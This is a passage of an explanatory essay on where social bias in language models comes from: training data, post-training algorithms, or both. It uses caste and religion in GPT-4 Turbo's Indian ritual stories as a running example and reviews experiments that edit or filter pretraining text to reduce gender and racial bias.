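| Uttar Pradesh | 9% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

Caste shares in the population predict far too many mixed-caste couples in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh. Caste shares in the stories give much closer predictions there, though they still predict too many in every state. The castes of bride and groom therefore seem nearly independent in the stories, although they are closely tied in real life. When the researchers asked for another or a different story, the rate of mixed marriages rose to between 48% and 68%.

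Seth and colleagues think this suggests that the model swaps identity labels in and out of a template instead of writing culturally informed stories. The training text could also be responsible. Writers may dwell on marriages between castes because they create conflict, and the prompt asked for caste where it was relevant, as it clearly is in such stories. The high rate would then be a skew inherited from the training text, even though it differs greatly from the rate among actual marriages.

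### The winner-take-all conjecture

Seth and colleagues conjecture from the results on religion that GPT-4 Turbo has a "winner-take-all" tendency, in which even a marginal advantage for one group in the training data leads to the near-total exclusion of others. Muslims are 14% of India's population, and Wikipedia and other common sources of training data contain a substantial amount of text by and about them, so the model was almost certainly trained on such text. Since Muslims hardly appeared in the stories, the researchers infer "systematic algorithmic bias rather than simple data scarcity". They suggest that the model generates what is statistically likely instead of reproducing the proportions in its data.

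If the conjecture is right, diversifying the corpus would be a weak remedy. Raising the minority's share of wedding passages from 4% to 20% would barely change the stories, because the majority's passages would still be more common. Minority weddings would appear noticeably in the stories only as their share of the corpus approached the majority's, and could then become dominant.

The conjecture fits the results for religion better than those for caste. A strict winner-take-all rule would leave only one caste category in each set of baseline stories, but the General castes' share ranged from 28% to 84%. In Tamil Nadu's birth stories, Other Backward Classes made up 46%. The claim about marginal advantages is also untested, because Hindus outnumber Muslims by at least four to one in each of the four states. Testing it would require two groups of nearly equal size in the relevant training text.

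### Does the result point to the algorithm?

Nobody outside OpenAI could compare the stories with GPT-4 Turbo's training text. Seth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model probably draws on a distribution closer to its training data than to the population. Their argument shows that the corpus contained text about Indian Muslims, but not how much of that text resembles an English story about a ritual in a particular state, which is the share that a model that added no bias of its own would reproduce.

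The missing number makes an enormous difference. If Muslims feature in a share s of the comparable text, and the model matches that share, the chance of getting no Muslim story in 100 independent attempts is

(1 − s)¹⁰⁰

If s is 14%, the Muslim share of India's population, the chance that a set of 100 stories includes no Muslims is 0.86¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 million. If s is 1%, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The model would have added no bias in either case. The chance drops below 5% only when s is above about 3%.

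The full set of baseline stories is a harder test for the data-centred view. About 1,100 of them had a clear religion, and about 2 of those were Muslim. If the Muslim share in comparable text were 1% for every state and ritual, a model that reproduced that share would write 11 Muslim stories on average, and would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing 2 or fewer. For the skew to come entirely from the training data, the average share in that text would have to be well below 1%.

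Training text would have to be very lopsided to account for all of the model's bias. In Uttar Pradesh, where Hindus are 80% of the population and Muslims 19%, even if 1% of the relevant passages were about Muslims, there would be about 24 times as many passages per Hindu as per Muslim. This is possible, since English-language writers may describe a state's "rituals" mainly when they write about Hindu customs. But it is a strong assumption, so it is reasonable to suspect that the model amplifies the bias in its training text. Confirming this would require comparing the model's output with matched training text.

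The proposed mechanism is less convincing. Sampling at temperature 1 draws text according to the model's probabilities rather than looking for the most likely text. Pretraining maximises likelihood, which pushes a model to match the proportions in its training text, not to exaggerate them. A model that strongly favours the largest group at temperature 1 must have acquired that preference some other way, for example through sharpening in post-training. GPT-4 Turbo had been through post-training, and the researchers had no base model to compare it with.

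The stories written with earlier ones in the prompt are weaker evidence than the baseline stories. By the end of a set, the prompt could contain 99 earlier stories, or almost 50,000 words. A few tribal funerals near the start could have influenced all the funerals that followed, which might explain how Odisha reached 97% "other". Each set of 100 may therefore be closer to one long experiment than to 100 separate ones. The chi-squared test assumes independent stories, so its significance levels for these two prompts aren't reliable.

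These stories are also weak evidence of whether the bias is algorithmic. A prompt that lists Hindu weddings and asks for something different is a new context with its own conditional distribution. A model that had learned its corpus perfectly might still write another Hindu wedding, with a different custom or conflict, because most writers would interpret the request that way.

The researchers list several limitations of their study. They tested only one model, whose developer often changes its models without announcing it, and their prompts may not resemble ordinary use. They worked only in English and call for tests in other languages. Records of minority castes are poor, so some labels may be wrong, though the researchers doubt this affects the main findings. All six identify as General caste, which they say may have influenced their analysis.

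They expect the results to apply to other models, because most have similar architectures and are trained on similar web text. That is reasonable, but similar results across models wouldn't favour an algorithmic cause, because models that had only inherited the same skew from the same text would also produce them.

The restriction to English may matter a good deal. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, StereoTales, of open-ended stories from recent models. They found that harmful associations changed with the language of the prompt and grew stronger against locally prominent groups. They studied stereotyping, so the result doesn't show whether a Hindi prompt would produce more or fewer Muslim weddings.

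### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full test on models released in 2026. Researchers have continued to study caste, but mostly caste stereotypes. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked which caste fitted a description, the models refused 1.0% of the time if the description was flattering, such as "pure", and 8.7% of the time if it was insulting. When they answered, they almost always picked the stereotypical caste.

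*ImplicitBBQ*, by Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, tested 11 models with questions that hinted at a person's group through customs or appearance. Worked examples in the prompt reduced the measured bias by 84%, but the remaining caste bias was four times as large as that for any other characteristic. Both tests supply the groups in advance, so they can't show which castes a model would include by default.

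*Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) reports a representation bias affecting marginalised castes, in tests that covered occupations and all of India's districts. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias*, an informal audit published by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to name the most intelligent engineer in an office. The models gave surnames associated with dominant castes, and none gave a Dalit one. The audit includes no counts. Its author attributes the pattern to the training data, but the same kind of observation can also be used to support the view that the model adds bias of its own.

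There is better evidence that newer models can concentrate on one answer at temperature 1. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question. In many cases a model gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. This makes a winner-take-all tendency more plausible, because the models failed to spread their answers even when told to. But the researchers didn't check how often each option appeared in the training text, so some of the preferences may have come from that text.

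The nearest counterpart to the Indian stories is *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), which gave six models the opening of a story about a talking animal of unstated sex and asked for up to three more sentences. Across 23,800 stories, the main character was masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%. The rest used "it", "they" or no pronouns. Changing the temperature made little difference.

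This study had a more useful reference than a census, because it could compare the models with 1,327 volunteers who had completed a nearly identical opening in earlier work. The animal was feminine in 13.4% of the volunteers' stories and masculine in 39.9%. Among the stories that gave the animal a sex, about 25% of the volunteers' were feminine, compared with 5% of the models', so the models were much more skewed. This doesn't show that the models were more skewed than their training text, because the volunteers were mostly readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site, and may write differently from the people whose text is in a web corpus.

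The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.1 made the animal masculine in 65.2% of its stories, the highest share of the six, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 34.3%. Even two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, behaved differently. Finkley and colleagues infer from these differences that post-training probably plays a role, but they can't rule out differences in pretraining data or architecture.

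## The view that data and algorithm cannot be separated

A third group of researchers rejects the assumption, shared by both views so far, that a skew comes mainly from either the text or the way developers build the model. Arriagada-Bruneau (2026), in *Bias in the Machine?*, uses the term "isolationist problem" for treating bias as a self-contained technical flaw when its sources rarely operate independently. The position includes a claim about causes and a claim about values, and experiments can test only the first.

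### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a machine-learning system from data collection to everyday use and identify seven sources of harm. Their first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had six, and the 2021 revision added learning bias, citing Hooker. The right-hand column below applies each source to the wedding stories.

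| Source | What goes wrong | In the wedding example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflects an unjust world | The minority is poorer and holds fewer of the lavish weddings that attract writers |
| Representation bias | The training sample contains too little of a group | The corpus has few passages about minority weddings |
| Measurement bias | A label is a poor stand-in for what it should capture | Ratings of story quality partly reflect familiarity |
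| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups that differ in relevant ways | The model gives minority weddings the majority's customs |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Compression harms the minority stories most |
| Evaluation bias | Test data doesn't represent the people the system will serve | The developer tests only majority stories |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended task | A publisher fills a schoolbook using a tool meant for drafting single stories |

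"Representation bias" here means a shortage in the training sample, so it is a possible cause of representational bias in the output.

Suresh and Guttag also criticize LeCun's 2020 remark about biased data for treating data as a finished object, detached from the people and choices that produced it, though they don't call the remark false.

They show why the distinctions matter with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that a heart-attack detector misses more cases in women and adds records of women who had heart attacks, which corrects the sample and improves the detector. A co-worker builds a tool that predicts how suitable job applicants are, using ratings that people gave earlier applicants. The tool favours men, and adding more women to the data changes nothing, because the new examples carry the same kind of ratings and so don't correct the measurement.

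Bias can be corrected at a different stage from the one that caused it. Suresh and Guttag suggest that sampling data more equally could help prevent learning bias, which arises during modelling. Oversampling might also counter historical bias, even when the original data was accurate.

### How several sources act at once

Suresh and Guttag say that their categories can overlap, and the effects of several sources can compound. In the corpus where 96% of wedding passages show the majority religion, the odds in its favor are 24 to 1. If the model learns the rarer passages less well and halves the minority's odds, the majority's odds become 48 to 1. If an app then samples from the model at a temperature of 0.8, and each religion has a single word, this raises the odds to the power 1.25. They become about 126 to 1, so 99.2% of the stories show the majority religion.

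Matching the corpus to the 80 to 20 population would by itself lower the share only to 93%. Fixing both the learning and the temperature, but not the corpus, would lower it to 96%.

The effect of each source also depends on the others. The temperature setting adds about 1 percentage point to the majority's share with the skewed corpus, but would add about 4 with a corpus that matched the population. Nobody can therefore say how much skew the temperature causes without describing the data, and dividing the skew between them requires a further convention.

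Arriagada-Bruneau cites a case in which balancing the data wasn't enough to remove bias. Degelin and colleagues studied grant-recommendation systems built on BERT and found a bias against Black lead researchers, even with balanced datasets that contained no explicit identity markers. After balancing, Asian and Hispanic researchers received disproportionately low-value recommendations.

### Are annotators' preferences data?

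Some causes of bias can be attributed to either the data or the algorithm. For example, if the annotators who supply preference data favour familiar-sounding text and the model learns this preference, its answers may concentrate on a few possibilities even though many would be acceptable. This is called mode collapse.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the annotators' taste a "data-level" cause of narrowing in a model's outputs. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace a similar narrowing to an "inherent algorithmic bias" in the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each paper argues that the cause it identifies would remain without the other.

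Xiao and colleagues focus on a standard part of RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Suppose a share h of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A a share m of the probability it assigns to the two. With the penalty at a strength of 1, the trained model's share for A is

mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

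If 70% of annotators prefer A and the reference model gives A a probability of 80%, the trained model gives it 90%, even if training captures the annotators' preferences perfectly. If the reference model had been evenly split, the trained model would have given A 70%. The "algorithmic" bias therefore arises only when the reference model already favors one option, and that imbalance may well come from the corpus.

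The data-level account has the same mixed character. Among answers that are equally good, *Verbalized Sampling* derives a final distribution proportional to the reference model's probabilities raised to the power

1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the annotators' taste for familiar text and β is the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses. If α is zero, no choice of β sharpens the distribution. If α is 0.5, the power is 2 when β is 0.5, but only 1.1 when β is 5. The same preference data can thus cause severe sharpening or almost none.

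Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. If annotators like two wedding stories equally and have no preference for familiar text, but the reference model favours one story by 80 to 20, standard training would leave that split unchanged. By the measure in *Verbalized Sampling*, nothing has gone wrong, because the power is 1. Xiao and colleagues would see a bias, because indifferent annotators imply a 50 to 50 split.

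The classification suggests where a developer might look for a remedy. If the problem is seen as one of data, the developer might recruit different annotators or correct their ratings for familiarity. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would fail, as it did in the hiring example. A developer who sees the problem as algorithmic would keep the ratings and change the training objective.

Xiao and colleagues tried the second approach, replacing most of the penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. The gap between the trained model's preferences and those it was meant to learn fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, two small open models. They measured this gap on pairs of chatbot answers, so the result doesn't show how social groups would be affected. They also kept the old penalty for answers that the reference model considered very unlikely, because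 removing it entirely had badly damaged one model's fluency. A group that the model almost never represented after pretraining might therefore gain little.

Neither remedy changes the pretraining corpus. For someone deciding whether to diversify that corpus, the distinction between it and the preference data matters more than whether preferences count as "data".

### Who decides what the data contains

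Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, argue that talk of biased data hides questions of power. In 2015, Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real, and the company cancelled their accounts. A dataset with more Indigenous names might have prevented these errors, but it wouldn't have settled who may decide what counts as a real name or whether Facebook needed a real-name policy.

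The same argument complicates the dispute over annotators. Miceli and colleagues interviewed data workers in Argentina who earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and crowdworkers in Venezuela, where inflation had made a pension nearly worthless. Such workers label data according to their clients' instructions, and those on online platforms risk a ban if they don't. Their labels may therefore reflect the client's preferences rather than their own, in which case hiring a more diverse group and giving them the same instructions would change little.

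Classification raises a similar problem. Seth and colleagues put nearly all of one set of Odisha funeral stories under "other" religions, so their count couldn't show whether one tribal religion had crowded out the rest. Anyone who diversifies a corpus also has to choose categories before counting anything.

Miceli and colleagues conclude that "data always remains biased", because every dataset expresses a worldview. That may be true in their sense, but it doesn't help a developer choose between a corpus with 4% minority weddings and one with 20%. Miceli and colleagues accept that debiasing sometimes reduces harm, and Arriagada-Bruneau calls technical tools essential, but both object to treating such tools as a complete solution. Arriagada-Bruneau wants developers to manage bias for as long as a system is in use, instead of declaring it solved before release.

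### Which distribution should be the target?

In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Suresh and Guttag argue that the people affected should have a say in whether an image search for "CEO" reflects that figure. Even an accurate statistic can't determine what a search engine should display.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six newer language models to invent a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. In reality, women make up 33.0% of chief executives and 49.8% of residents, while an equal split between women and men would make it 50%. Whether the models overcorrected, and by how much, depends on which of these figures they should match.

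Zheng and colleagues point out that an invented character has no true identity, so no single story can be wrong. Only the pattern over many stories is open to criticism. They then argue for population shares in two steps:

- The prompt names a country and leaves the person open, so the country's residents are the people whose representation counts. Current chief executives are a poor default, because barriers to promotion and discrimination helped determine who they are.
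- Each resident should carry equal weight, unless someone gives a reason for a different rule. This yields the population shares.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, the choice of target, which Zheng and colleagues present as a premise that others may reject. This choice has a large effect on the scores. Zheng and colleagues generated 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles, and measured distance from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. The six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61 against population-based targets. Scoring the same characters against equal shares instead changed the scores for individual combinations of place and role by 0.28 to 0.36 on average.

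Suppose a user asks for a story about a wedding in a fictional village. If the village is in Uttar Pradesh, the religious mix of the state's population can serve as a target, but an invented country has no population to match. If every religion gets an equal share, that share depends on how many religions are listed. It is 50% with two religions and 10% with ten. The shares in the corpus could also be used, but they reflect only what earlier authors wrote. That may be fine for a reader who wants a traditional folk tale, but perhaps not for a teacher who wants all the pupils to find themselves in the stories.

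Historical scenes allow less choice about which groups to show. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 were all white men, so depicting groups in equal shares or in proportion to today's population would be inaccurate. Zheng and colleagues accept that matching the record can be justified in historical reconstruction. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates questions of fact from questions of value. Its results for ten models show that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire where differences between groups matter.

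Even here, the corpus differs from the historical record. A story set in the streets of Philadelphia that summer could include women, free Black residents and enslaved servants, about whom far less text survives than about the delegates. A story that matched the city's population would include them more often than one that matched the corpus. A developer therefore needs a target for each kind of request, and the right target may differ between two scenes in the same city.

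One practical response is to have someone state the target explicitly. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system for image generators that lets the user choose equal shares, real-world statistics or a custom mix. The system writes prompts in those proportions, and the results can be checked against the stated choice. Nizam and Davis don't claim to know the correct target, and acknowledge that a user could pick a biased one.

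### The reply from the other two camps

Defenders of the first two views can accept most of this and still insist on asking which change will bring the output closer to the target a developer has chosen. They can answer it by making one change, holding everything else fixed and measuring the output again.

On the data side, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether low variety is built into language models. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If answers split 80 to 20 between two options, this chance is 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. For a 95 to 5 split, it is about 0.91. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the people who had answered three social surveys. After enough fine-tuning on the survey answers,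 all four came close to the human level. On programming tasks, some models started out too varied and also moved towards the human level.

This is good evidence that suitable data can correct a skew in variety. However, a 20 to 80 split gets the same score as an 80 to 20 split, so the measure alone can't show that the right groups appear. Skobelev and colleagues changed the post-training data, not the corpus, and trained the models to imitate examples instead of learning from preferences. They note that the narrowing caused by preference training can persist no matter how much preference data developers add.

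On the other side, Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* that a perfectly balanced dataset is often unobtainable, so developers may need to change the training objective. They concede that formal definitions of fairness can conflict and that people have to choose between them. But Xiao and colleagues' experiment shows that developers can test a new objective while keeping the preference data the same. In the wedding example, too, a developer who repaired only the corpus could see the majority's share fall from 99% to 93% without first deciding whether the data or the algorithm caused the remaining excess.

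## Whether changing the training text changes the bias

Researchers can test the data-centred view by editing a model's training text, training the model again and comparing the two versions. If nothing else differs, the edit must have caused any change too large to be chance. These experiments have repeatedly lowered scores for gender bias, so the training text is at least one cause. But they have mostly measured associations, such as whether a model links nurses with women, rather than how often each group appears in the text a model writes.

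### Swapping groups in the training text

The best-known way to edit training text is counterfactual data augmentation. If the corpus contains "The nurse said she was tired", software swaps the gendered word and adds "The nurse said he was tired" alongside the original.

Suppose a corpus has 90 sentences in which a nurse is "she" and 10 in which a nurse is "he". Adding a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped gives 100 of each. The same balancing happens for "doctor", "engineer" and every other word that appears near a gendered one, so nobody has to know in advance which words are stereotyped. The total numbers of male and female terms also become equal.

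A variant replaces sentences instead of adding copies, which keeps the corpus the same size. If one of two groups has a share p, and the software swaps each sentence with probability s, the group's new share is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

Swapping half the passages (s = ½) makes the majority's share one half, whatever p was. In the corpus where 96% of wedding passages show the majority religion, swapping about 17% of the passages would lower the majority's share to 80%, if the swapped passages were convincing.

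### Where swapping goes wrong

Simple rules for swapping gendered words can fail even on pronouns, because "her" sometimes corresponds to "him" and sometimes to "his". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) tried two rule-based tools on a sentence in which a woman kisses "her friends cheek". One tool wrote "him friends cheek" and the other changed nothing. Racial terms are even harder to swap, because "black" and "white" often just refer to colours.

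Qian and colleagues therefore trained a language model to do the rewriting, using 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages that 524 crowdworkers helped produce. Given a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target group, the model changes every reference to that person to match the group and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

A grammatical rewrite can still get facts wrong. When told to change the subject to a man, the model turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about "King Victor", an unmarried king who lived with his mother in Buckingham Palace. Qian and colleagues accept such inventions in fairness research, but warn that the method may not suit tasks that depend on real-world facts, such as detecting misinformation. They suggest training the model not to change references to known people.

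Names are hard to change consistently because they only hint at a person's group. When crowdworkers were told to make "Malcolm" African American, some changed the name and others assumed that Malcolm was already Black. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) say that most methods of reducing bias also have difficulty recognising sentences that involve biology, such as "She needs to see a gynecologist". Qian and colleagues left references to the body unchanged when they changed a person's gender, so that the text would include transgender people.

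Swapping also weakens associations indiscriminately, so it would affect accurate, harmless links as well as the one between women and shopping. Qian and colleagues chose to weaken them all because deciding which ones are harmful is often subjective.

### Retraining on a rewritten corpus

In 2022, Qian and colleagues used their rewriting model to train FairBERTa, a counterpart to RoBERTa, which is a relative of BERT. They divided RoBERTa's training text into passages of 256 tokens. In each passage that mentioned a suitable person, they picked a word that indicated gender, race or age and changed it to refer to a randomly chosen group. The corpus stayed the same size. They ran the experiment on a 16-gigabyte part of the text and on all 160 gigabytes.

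In the table, the HolisticBias figure is the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two terms for race, that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. The WEAT and SEAT figure is the percentage of tests that found a significant association between a group and a concept. Lower is better for both. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

| Test | 16 GB, original | 16 GB, rewritten | 160 GB, original | 160 GB, rewritten |
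|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| All groups, WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Bias fell in ten of the 14 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in three. It fell in all four gender comparisons, while the results for race and age were mixed. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary language tasks, so reducing the bias did not weaken general ability.

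The results on race may be weaker partly because the rewriting changed race less often. Pronouns indicate gender in much of English text, while writers mention race far less. When Trhlik and colleagues later applied the same rewriting model to the BabyLM corpus, it changed gender in 79.0% of passages and race in only 5.9%.

The 160-gigabyte comparison is also less tightly controlled than the smaller one, because its baseline was the RoBERTa model published in 2019, while Qian and colleagues trained the other three models themselves. Neither comparison separates the effect of changing which groups the text mentions from other effects of rewriting a corpus with a model, which might also tidy up clumsy sentences.

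Trhlik and colleagues used a control to address a similar problem. Their small BERT-like model takes about 30 hours of processor time to train, compared with more than 500 for BERT. For every BabyLM sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender flipped, which made the corpus about 59% larger. As the control, they built a second corpus by duplicating the same number of randomly chosen sentences. If repetition alone reduced bias, the two corpora should have had similar effects.

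The gender-flipped copies clearly reduced the model's bias, measured as the average of its StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Both corpora hurt the model's language skills to a similar degree, although the model trained on flipped copies nearly caught up with longer training. Trhlik and colleagues compared the models over the same 140,000 training steps, so the models with larger corpora didn't get extra training. They also repeated the augmentation experiment with four random seeds and got similar results. These results are good evidence that gender balance, rather than the size of the corpus, caused most of the reduction in bias.

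Rewriting the corpus with Qian and colleagues' model reduced bias more than augmentation did, and slightly improved language skills. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting introduced more varied wording and covered race as well as gender. But they didn't run a control for this version, and they think the gain in language skills may have come from better word order in poorly written sentences.

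### Editing a short stretch of pretraining

The unedited BabyLM model picked up its bias early in training. If later text can still undo that bias, researchers could avoid the expense of retraining a large model from the beginning. They could return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and repeat only the training that followed.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) changed the training text for four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model had originally trained on about 300 billion tokens. The study repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7%, of that training with the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, it also tried replacing the pronouns in the last 21%.

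Unlike augmentation, this edit went only one way, so it made the last part of the text overwhelmingly feminine rather than balanced.

Models of every size then chose the stereotypical pronoun less often on a version of WinoBias. The largest went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell for all sizes, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. The edit did little harm to general language ability.

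Part of the improvement on WinoBias could have come from a general preference for the pronoun the models had just been reading, rather than from reduced bias. Biderman and colleagues showed the model, for example, a sentence about a mover who asks a librarian where to find the books, and asked whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". If "her" fits the stereotype in half of the questions, a model that always answered "her" would score 50%, the same as a model with no bias. The reversal in the largest model is harder to explain this way, because always giving the same answer wouldn't push the score far below 50%.

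The effect was also large for such a small edit. If masculine forms made up 60% of gendered pronouns throughout the original training text, replacing them in the last 7% would lower their overall share only to about 56%. If all the text had equal influence, the model would hardly have changed. Later text evidently had more influence, so a developer could get a large effect by placing balanced text late in pretraining. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much a similar number of edits would do if spread through the whole corpus.

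Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned this approach into a general procedure. They applied it to two OLMo 2 models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had released the training text and checkpoints. For gender bias, the procedure had four steps:

1. Select test items. WinoBias has 783 pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The researchers selected pairs in which the model linked the pronoun to the right profession when it fitted the stereotype and to the wrong one when it didn't.
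2. Match documents. They searched the next stretch of training text for documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs.
3. Edit the documents. They changed every stereotypical pronoun in them to the opposite gender, using a grammar tool to choose between forms such as "her" and "hers". Professions with male and female stereotypes had separate experiments.
4. Retrain. They resumed training from a checkpoint on the edited text, with all other documents and settings unchanged, and tested the model again.

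The edits changed between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. The smaller model trained on the edited text for 500 steps and the larger one for 150. Afterwards, both models' accuracy depended less on whether the pronoun fitted the stereotype, for both kinds of profession. Bias fell more in the smaller model, which had been more biased before the training.

Nadkarni and colleagues also retrained the models on the original text, and ran each version three times because even identical runs gave different results, which they attribute to the way training is spread over many processors. They had selected the items on which a model had just shown bias, so some of that bias would probably have disappeared by chance in any new run. Comparing the edited version with a rerun on the original text accounts for this. The estimates for the larger model are still rough,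 since they are based on only 29 items for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

The researchers stress that they don't claim to have found the sole cause of the bias, since an edit only has to change the model's behaviour measurably to demonstrate a causal effect. Their parallel experiment on facts shows how much a plausible edit can miss. A model might learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both. When the researchers replaced the documents containing both terms, just before the model would have learned such facts, it learned fewer of them, but its accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The model stopped learning the facts altogether only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, up to 43.7% of all the documents.

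Something similar probably applies to gender. A model could learn that mechanics are men from a document that uses the name "Dave" and no pronouns, or from text it read before the edit. The fact that some bias remained after the pronoun swap is therefore not evidence that the algorithm caused it. The edits also came early in pretraining, so they don't show how biased a finished model would have been. The Pythia experiment is better evidence on that question, because its edits ran to the end of pretraining.

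### Deleting toxic text

Developers can also make a corpus less biased by removing text. Automatic classifiers labeled 3.39% of the sentences in the BabyLM corpus as toxic or hateful. When Trhlik and colleagues deleted them all, the model's bias fell significantly, with a slight loss of language skills. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences caused a similar loss of skills but didn't reduce bias as much, so the content of the deleted sentences must have mattered, not just their number.

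In another version, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rewrote the toxic sentences in inoffensive language. Bias fell surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that Llama may have added its own biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that the stereotypes survived the rewriting, because the prompt told Llama to preserve each sentence's meaning. If so, the claims about groups in toxic sentences contribute more to bias than the rude wording does.

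Deleting text may reduce stereotyping while worsening under-representation. The list of sexual terms that Stranisci and colleagues tested caught sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people. It also caught 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3% of those mentioning men. It caught 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, though regions needed only 50 sentences to be included, so this sample may be small. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

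The choice of filter makes a large difference. A toxicity classifier built for another corpus, Dolma, flagged only 8.1% of the same Central American sentences. The filters also missed material they were supposed to catch. MD-Judge, a model that checks text for safety, flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful representation after all four filters had passed them.

Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and could explain what would be lost by removing them. They cited practical information, such as how to examine a wart, for 76 sentences and the representation of a group for 37. Stranisci and colleagues didn't train a model on the filtered text, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't report which groups disappeared along with the toxic sentences. A developer who relied only on a stereotype score could therefore make a group rarer in the corpus and count the result as a success.

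### Adding text in more languages

The available evidence suggests that training a model on more languages often does not make it represent more cultures. This evidence comes from comparing existing models rather than retraining them.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared answers from OpenAI models and Google's Gemma models with people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. It compared the spread of answers, not only the average. As models became better at a language, their answers did not reliably move closer to those of its speakers. They did for Portuguese, but the pattern was inconsistent for some other languages.

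*CultureScope* (2025) tested models' knowledge of Spanish and Chinese culture, and found that performance depended on knowing the culture, not just the language. Longer reasoning didn't reliably make up for missing knowledge. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 leading models on 1,064 questions drawn from local sources in 11 language groups. Models with strong multilingual skills could still do much worse on local culture, which is consistent with uneven coverage in the training data. Letting models look up information gave only limited and uneven improvements.

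These results fit the data-centred view that a model learns about a culture from text about that culture. A Hindi translation of an American website adds Hindi text to a corpus but no descriptions of Indian weddings. Developers who want cultural range should therefore select text by subject and origin as well as language. However, the tests measure facts and values, so they can't show whether adding Hindi text would change which religions appear in an English story.

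### Whether an early fix survives later training

Companies usually train a model further between pretraining and release, so a better corpus is of limited use if that later training cancels its effect. Results for simple classifiers are mixed. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tests models that were first trained with objectives designed to reduce bias and then fine-tuned with no further precautions. It reports benefits on tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations from short biographies. The early fix changed the training objective, not the corpus.

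In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination afterwards on two classification tasks. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained that discrimination better than the model's earlier bias did.

FairBERTa allows a more direct comparison because Qian and colleagues rewrote the pretraining text, the fine-tuning text, both or neither. They then changed the groups mentioned in the test questions and measured how often the model's answers changed. The table gives this percentage averaged over five tasks, and lower is better.

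| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | 16 GB models | 160 GB models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Rewritten | Original | 4.25 | 3.57 |
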